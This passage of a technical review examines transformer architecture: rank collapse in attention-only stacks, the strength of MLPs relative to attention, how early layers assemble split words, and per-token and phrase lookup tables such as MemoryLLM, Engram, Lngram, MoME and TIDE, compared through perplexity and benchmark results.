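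The variant with random MLPs still has neurons that respond nonlinearly, so it isn't an attention-only model. Some of those neurons will respond to useful combinations by chance, and trained attention and later layers can use those responses. The variant's perfect score on retrieval therefore doesn't show that the task can be done without neurons.

Fixed mixing always adds some part of the earlier tokens to the stream at the current token, so a trained MLP could in principle learn to recognise a split word, such as "Liber" followed by "tarian". But the mixing can't single out the previous token when a word is split or ignore it when a word is whole. The fixed-mixing model's loss on ordinary text was about 1 nat higher than the standard model's, though the experiment doesn't show how much of this came from split words and how much from missing induction heads.

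### Rank collapse and residual connections

*Attention is Not All You Need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) is sometimes cited to argue that transformers need MLPs. It proves that a stack of pure attention layers, without MLPs or residual connections, makes the vectors at all positions more and more alike. In the limit, the matrix of these vectors has rank one, and the model can no longer tell the tokens apart. This rank collapse is doubly exponential in depth.

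A case with two tokens that can attend to each other shows why it is so fast. Let $\delta = x_1 - x_2$ be the difference between their vectors, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the weights that the two tokens give to the first one. Without a residual connection, and leaving out the usual scaling, the difference after one layer is

$$\delta' = (a_1 - a_2)\, W_{OV}\,\delta, \qquad |a_1 - a_2| \le \tfrac{1}{4}\,\big|\delta^\top W_{QK}\,\delta\big| .$$

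Both tokens receive an average of the same two vectors, so their outputs differ only if they weight these vectors differently. Similar tokens have similar weights, so the bound on the new difference is proportional to the cube of the old one. If the constants multiply to 1, a difference of 0.5 is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. In a language model the first token can attend only to itself, which slows the collapse. The difference becomes $(1-a_2)\,W_{OV}\,\delta$, which can shrink by a similar factor in each layer but isn't cubed.

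A residual connection changes the formula to $\delta' = \delta + (a_1 - a_2)\,W_{OV}\,\delta$. When the tokens are similar, the second term is tiny, so the old difference passes through almost unchanged. Ordinary transformers have residual connections in every layer, so the theorem doesn't show that they need MLPs.

Ndubuaku and colleagues confirmed this in practice. In their 20-layer attention-only model, the vectors' effective number of dimensions never fell below 173 of 512 in any layer. Removing the residual connections raised the loss by 0.75 nats, far more than leaving out the MLPs did at equal model size. Attention-only models with 48 layers also trained without trouble. However, they couldn't remove the normalization of the queries and keys, because training failed without it at the learning rate they had chosen.

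Collapse is still a danger when layers stay random. Dong, Noci and colleagues also tested a transformer in which only the input and output embeddings are trained. It added ten-digit numbers perfectly with two layers, but with eight layers its accuracy fell to 23.5 percent. Its vectors for different tokens also became more alike with depth. MixiT avoided this collapse because its mixing table gives each position a full share of its own vector.

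### How strongly an MLP can move tokens

Researchers have since added the MLP to the theory to study when its effect can outweigh attention's. Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus (2026), in *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics*, treat each token as a point on a sphere that moves as it passes through the layers. Attention moves each point based on the positions of all the others, while the MLP moves it based only on its own position.

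They prove that the MLP's strength has a threshold. Attention adds a weighted average of vectors $Vx_j$, and since every $x_j$ has length 1, this average can't be longer than $\lVert V \rVert_{\text{op}}$, the most by which the value matrix $V$ can stretch any vector. If the MLP always pushes harder than that towards a chosen point, it can bring almost any set of tokens arbitrarily close to the point, whatever the attention matrices are.

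Some attention matrices prevent any MLP below the threshold from holding the tokens at one point. For example, if $V$ turns each vector by 90 degrees, attention pushes tokens gathered at one point sideways with strength 1, and a weaker MLP can't hold them there. A useful language model should not gather its tokens like this, because it would make the same prediction at every position. The theorem measures how much control an MLP could have, and the researchers extend it to several gathering points.

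They also compared the two forces in trained models. In nanoGPT, a model with the design of GPT-2 small, the strongest MLP push they could find exceeded the bound on attention in several early layers. In Pythia-410M, this happened in a few middle layers and again near the end. In TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the MLP push was weak in most layers and came close to the bound in the last one. Of the three models, only nanoGPT fits the idea that early MLPs affect tokens unusually strongly.

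The evidence is indirect even there, because the researchers searched the whole sphere for the place where the MLP pushes hardest, and real tokens may never be near it. Their further experiments suggest that the MLP dominates only in small regions. That would be consistent with a neuron that responds only to a particular word, but they did not check which tokens, if any, fall in those regions.

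## Whether early layers do work that a lookup table could do

A model that joins "Liber" and "tarian" whenever "Libertarian" occurs repeats the same computation and gets the same result. Some researchers therefore think that early layers mostly recompute results that a table could store. MLP0 in a model with parallel blocks is already equivalent to such a table. A table could replace more of the early layers only if their output depends on just the last few tokens and the combinations that matter are few enough to store. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible triples, though most of them never occur.

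### How much earlier text the first layers use

In the same series of posts that traced the lookup of athletes' sports, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether early layers depend mainly on nearby text. Their hypothesis was that the first 10 to 20 percent of layers do local processing, and that text more than about ten tokens back has an influence only later. They took arbitrary passages from the Pile and recorded the residual stream at a token. Then they cut the passage down to the last few tokens, ran the model again and compared the two vectors at each layer:

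$$\text{similarity}^l = \cos\big(x^l_{\text{full}} - \mu^l,\; x^l_{\text{short}} - \mu^l\big).$$

Here $\mu^l$ is the stream averaged over all tokens. Without subtracting it, any two vectors would look similar, because a large part of the stream is the same for every token.

With five tokens of text, the similarity was much higher in early layers than in later ones. It fell gradually over about the first ten layers, levelled off, then rose in the last layer. But it was below 1 even at the start, and ten tokens of text usually didn't bring it close to 1. The team suggests squaring the similarity to interpret it. If the stream contained 100 independent pieces of information, a similarity of 0.9 would mean about 81 of them were the same in both runs.

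The first layer already uses neighbouring tokens. When the team kept only the current token and the start token, the similarity was much lower than with five tokens, even right after layer 0. They were checking whether the early vectors stay similar after the text is cut only because each layer changes the stream slightly, leaving them mostly the token's own embedding.

The results also varied by kind of token. With ten tokens of text, the similarity after layer 0 was very high for alphabetic tokens other than common words, lower for common words such as "the" and "they", and much lower for full stops, commas and line breaks. The team guesses that a model must join word fragments before it can do much else with them, while "the" needs no joining, so the model can start processing more distant text at once. A comma may also collect information about a clause longer than ten tokens. For full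 stops and line breaks, part of the difference may come from the method, because those near the start of a text sometimes act as attention sinks, and cutting the text moves an ordinary full stop close to the start.

For word-like tokens, then, the first layers depend almost entirely on nearby text. This doesn't mean that a table could store their output, since five tokens can form about $3 \times 10^{23}$ sequences. The comparison also used the whole residual stream, so it can't separate attention's contribution from the MLPs'.

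### MLPs that read only the current token

The redesigned model from Apple, MemoryLLM, makes every MLP replaceable by a table. Jaiswal and colleagues gave all MLPs the token's original embedding $x^0$ as their input, whatever layer they are in:

$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \text{Attn}(x^l) + \text{MLP}_l(x^0).$$

Attention still reads the residual stream. After training, one can run each MLP on all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, store the outputs and discard the MLPs. For the largest model, which has 24 layers of width 2,048, the table would hold about 6.3 billion values, roughly eight times the number of weights in the MLPs. But the model uses only the rows for the tokens in its text, so most of the table can stay in slower storage.

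Since no MLP in this design receives context, only attention can join the pieces of a split word. The table shows perplexity after training on 50 billion tokens. Active parameters are those left after the MLPs are converted to lookup tables.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Web text (C4) | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 737 million | 737 million | 19.73 | 25.49 |
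| MemoryLLM | 1,208 million | 402 million | 20.93 | 27.26 |
| MemoryLLM | 737 million | 245 million | 22.08 | 29.98 |
| Standard | 265 million | 265 million | 23.19 | 32.22 |

At equal total size, the standard model's loss was lower than MemoryLLM's by 0.11 nats on web text and 0.16 on Wikipedia text. A gap of 0.11 nats means the standard model gave the right token about 12 percent more probability. These gaps estimate how much MLPs benefit from receiving context. MemoryLLM still did better than a standard model with slightly more active parameters, so tables without context are useful too. Measuring how useful they are would require training the same attention blocks with no MLPs.

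Jaiswal and colleagues also found that in layer 0 of the largest model, similar tokens, such as personal names or punctuation marks, activated similar neurons. Halving the output of every MLP lowered accuracy from 51.6 to 31.7 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only from 52.3 to 50.1 percent on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense inference. The researchers conclude that recalling facts depends on these MLPs more than reasoning does. WinoGrande is poor evidence for this, because each question has two options and the intact model already scored close to chance.

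Removing the first few of these MLPs does large damage, which fits the idea that facts about single tokens matter mainly at the start. But early layers would have more effect in this design anyway. All the MLPs read the same embedding, and a vector written in layer 0 reaches every later block, while the same vector written in layer 20 reaches only the last few.

To close the gap to the standard model, the researchers built a hybrid that moved part of each MLP's parameters to a module that reads the residual stream and left the rest as a per-token table. With three eighths of the parameters in the new module, the hybrid nearly matched a standard model of 1.2 billion parameters after training on 150 billion tokens. Putting a smaller share in the module left a larger gap. This suggests that more than half of the MLP parameters, but not all of them, can work without context with little loss in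 performance.

The hybrid doesn't show that the missing part was word detection. Jaiswal and colleagues describe the new module as "a linear dense module", and without a nonlinear step it couldn't detect a pair of tokens either. They also changed every layer in the same way. Restricting only the first few MLPs to the current token would test the early layers directly.

### Engram, a table of short phrases

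A table can also store phrases, so it can cover words split into several tokens. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) at Peking University and DeepSeek added such a table, called Engram, to a transformer. They argue that ordinary models waste early layers on "static reconstruction", rebuilding fixed names and phrases step by step. Their example comes from earlier work that decoded a model's vector at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". The vector stood for a country in the first three layers, then for a title, and only in layer 6 for Diana herself.

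Engram first merges tokens that differ only in features such as capitalization or a leading space, which reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23 percent. At each position, it then looks up the phrases formed by the last two and the last three tokens. There are too many possible phrases to give each its own table row, so a hash function converts each phrase into a row number, and several phrases can share a row.

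Engram limits the confusion by using eight hash functions for each phrase length, each with its own table. Suppose one phrase has the number 100 and another has 107, and each phrase's row is the remainder after dividing its number by the number of rows. A table with 7 rows puts both in row 2. A table with 11 rows puts them in rows 1 and 8, so the two phrases still get different vectors overall. Engram's real hash functions are more complicated but work on the same principle.

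The vectors from all the tables together form one long vector $e_t$. A gate then determines how much of it enters the residual stream:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}, \qquad z_t = \frac{\text{norm}(x_t)\cdot\text{norm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{output}_t = \alpha_t\, W_V e_t .$$

The gate compares the retrieved vector with the current stream $x_t$, which contains context from earlier attention blocks. If $z_t = 3$, 95 percent of the output passes through, and if $z_t = -3$, 5 percent does. This lets the gate suppress a vector that belongs to another phrase in the same row, or one that doesn't fit the context. A small convolution then mixes in outputs from a few earlier positions, and the model adds the result to the stream before the layer's attention block.

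At "tarian", Engram can retrieve a vector for "Libertarian" even if no attention head has attended to "Liber". Longer names still need the rest of the model. For example, the last three tokens of Diana's title are probably "Princess", "of" and "Wales", which identify the title but not the person who held it.

### Trading experts for table rows

Cheng and colleagues used mixture-of-experts models, which split each MLP into many smaller ones, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token. The unused experts add parameters but no computation for that token, as do table rows that the model doesn't read. The researchers could therefore move parameters from experts to the table without changing total size or computation.

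In a model of 9.9 billion parameters, the loss was 1.7248 when all these spare parameters were in experts, and 1.7109 when about 80 percent were in experts and 20 percent in the table. This drop of 0.0139 nats means the model gave the right token about 1.4 percent more probability on average. With only 40 percent in experts, the model was about as good as with experts alone, and with even fewer it was worse. The best split was similar in a model of 5.7 billion parameters. A table can therefore do some of the work of MLPs, but these experts were spread over the whole depth of the model, so the result is only weak evidence about the early ones.

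A larger comparison used two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion were active for each token. One had 72 routed experts per layer, while the other had 55 and a table of 5.7 billion parameters.

| Test | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| MMLU, broad knowledge | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| TriviaQA, trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA, facts about particular things | 19.2 | 19.4 |
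| BBH, varied reasoning | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge, harder school science | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| MATH, competition problems | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Finding several items in a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |

The largest gains are on reasoning and long texts, not on TriviaQA and PopQA, where they should be if the table only stored facts. The long-text scores come after further training on such texts. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains to the table freeing early layers for other work and letting attention handle more distant text. To support this explanation, they looked at where the table works best and how it changes the vectors inside the model.

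### Evidence that the table relieves early layers

To test placement, Cheng and colleagues added a table of 1.6 billion parameters to a 12-layer model and varied its position. Without a table, the loss was 1.808. With the whole table in a single layer, the loss was lowest in the second layer, at 1.770. It was higher in the first layer, and it also rose as the table moved deeper. Dividing the table between the second and sixth layers reduced the loss slightly, to 1.768. They suggest that an early table saves more work, but that in the first layer the gate has no context to use because attention hasn't run yet.

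They then applied the logit lens, which feeds the stream from a middle layer directly into the unembedding to see what the model would predict at that point. In the models with Engram, these predictions were closer to the final ones, especially in the early layers. However, a table of two- and three-token phrases can also store which token usually comes next, as simple statistical language models do. The early predictions might improve for that reason alone, even if the early layers still joined words as they do without Engram.

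The researchers also compared the two large models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when pairs of inputs with similar vectors in one layer also have similar vectors in the other. At the last token of names, layer 5 of the model with Engram was most similar to about layer 12 of the model without it. They conclude that Engram has an effect similar to adding layers.

The method exaggerates this effect near the start of the model. For each layer, it averages the positions of the five most similar layers in the other model. If one compared a model with itself, the five layers most similar to layer 1 would probably be layers 1 to 5. Their average is 3, which would look like a gain of two layers. This bias can't explain a shift from 5 to 12, though. Comparing two models without Engram, trained from different random starting weights, would show how large a shift can arise by chance.

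With Engram's output set to zero, the trained model kept only 29 percent of its original score on TriviaQA, but 93 percent on C3, a Chinese reading test. This shows that the model had stored many facts in Engram's lookup table. The scores may overstate how much more TriviaQA depends on the table, because C3 is multiple-choice and even a badly damaged model keeps part of its score by guessing. A model with no table may store the same facts somewhere other than its early layers.

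Even if Engram takes over work from the early layers, it takes it from both attention and the MLPs, because the table replaces both the copying of "Liber" to "tarian" and the detection of the pair. Its success suggests that some of this work is local and repetitive, but doesn't show whether attention or the MLPs did it. Repeating Busigin and Pinter's experiments on models with and without Engram could help tell them apart. If the table takes over the MLPs' part, zeroing an early MLP at the last fragment of a split word should lower canonicity less in the model with Engram.

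### A conflicting result on placement

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports an independent test of phrase tables that, much like Engram, use hashing and a context gate. The team tried the tables at different depths, keeping the table size the same.

| Position of the table | Loss | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.585 | 45.44 |
| 1st layer | 1.541 | 47.30 |
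| 2nd layer | 1.541 | 47.94 |
| 4th layer | 1.544 | 46.89 |
| 10th layer | 1.544 | 46.62 |
| 15th layer | 1.543 | 47.37 |
| 25th layer | 1.541 | 47.40 |

Putting the table in the second layer gave the best benchmark average of any single position, but no depth was consistently better. The loss was the same with the table in the 25th layer as in the first or second. A table in the 25th layer can't supply phrases to the 24 layers before it, so its benefit must have another source, such as stored information about the next token. An early table might still take over work from the early layers and happen to reach the same loss, but the improvement in loss isn't evidence of this, because a table near the end of the model produces it too.

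It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. Cheng and colleagues used a shallower model and trained it on about 180 tokens per active parameter, compared with 300 in the Qwen experiments. Longer training might reduce the advantage of an early table, but neither study tested this. The Qwen Team chose the second layer so that the computer can fetch the table rows from slower memory while the first layer runs.

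At a fixed total size, the Qwen developers' results agree with Engram's on loss but not on benchmarks. Moving 25 percent of the parameters from experts to lookup tables lowered the loss from 1.202 to 1.197, but the benchmarks showed no clear improvement, and the MMLU score fell from 68.25 to 67.71. The gains in the placement table are larger because those models got lookup tables in addition to their experts. The final Qwen design also keeps its experts and adds 51 billion parameters of phrase tables, so its developers found the tables worth having as extra capacity. Their experiments don't support the claim that replacing experts with a table leaves more of the model free for reasoning.

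### Lookups that depend on context

A completely static function of the last few tokens would need no gate. When Cheng and colleagues removed Engram's context gate, the loss rose more than it did for most other changes to the design. In their examples, the gate opens at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". But the large model has eight gate values for each token, and they showed the ones that best matched such patterns.

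Other designs use context to choose the row itself. *Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the token numbers in Engram's keys with symbols computed from the residual stream. The model applies a learned linear map to the stream and keeps only the sign of each result. For example, results of 0.7, −0.2, 1.1 and −0.5 become the bits 1, 0, 1 and 0, which identify one of 16 symbols. The symbols from the last two or three positions then select a row, so the same phrase can lead to different rows in different contexts.

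In a comparison of three mixture-of-experts models with about 2 billion parameters, the average score on five benchmarks was 51.5 percent with experts alone, 52.3 percent with Engram and 52.9 percent with Lngram. Lngram's lead over Engram could come from its use of context or from avoiding hash collisions. Logit-lens and CKA comparisons for Lngram gave results like Engram's, with a shift of two to three layers in the middle of the model.

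Zheng and colleagues also tested the claim about depth by removing one of the 24 layers from the Lngram design before training. The shorter model averaged 52.1 percent, still above the full-depth model with experts alone, although it did worse on two of the five benchmarks. This is better evidence than CKA that a lookup can replace some depth. It doesn't show that the removed layer would have joined tokens into words, because the lookup module was present both near the start and in the middle of the model.

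*MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) can be used to estimate how much context adds to a per-token table. Its method stores several vectors for each token and uses the residual stream to choose among them, so "python" can have different vectors for the animal and the programming language. The paper compares this method with other tables of the same size, 151 million parameters, in a model that has 135 million parameters besides the table, and measures loss in bits per byte of text.

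| Table | Loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8785 |
| Two-token phrases | 0.8636 |
| Single tokens | 0.8633 |
| Single tokens, with context choosing among vectors | 0.8621 |
| The same, with similar tokens sharing vectors | 0.8610 |

Here the phrase table was no better than the single-token table. At this size, most of the benefit may therefore come from storing more about each token, as in the effective-embedding account of MLP0, rather than from joining tokens. The comparison isn't exact, because the tables feed into different parts of the model. The single-token table lowered the loss by 0.0152, and choosing by context lowered it by another 0.0012, so a static table produced more than nine tenths of the total improvement.

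An MLP may also be worse than a table at storing facts about single tokens. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, point out that an MLP can't easily give very different outputs for very similar inputs. Suppose the vectors of two tokens are a distance $\delta$ apart, and the MLP can stretch distances by at most a factor $L$. If the correct outputs are a distance $C$ apart, the MLP's error on at least one of the tokens is no smaller than

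$$\frac{C - L\delta}{2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, $L = 2$ and $C = 1$, the error is at least 0.4. A lookup table has no such limit, because each token has its own row. Researchers found that in a standard model with about a billion parameters, pairs such as "their" and "there", or two different years, had nearly the same vector through most layers when they appeared in the same sentence.

TIDE adds several per-token tables to every layer and keeps the ordinary MLPs. A router uses the context to weight the tables, and an empty slot lets a layer ignore them. After 200 billion tokens of training, a version with eight tables had a lower loss than the standard model on both rare and common tokens. The tables also added parameters, so part of the gain may come from the model's greater size. Because every layer can read the tables, the result doesn't show that information about single tokens is useful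 only in the early layers.
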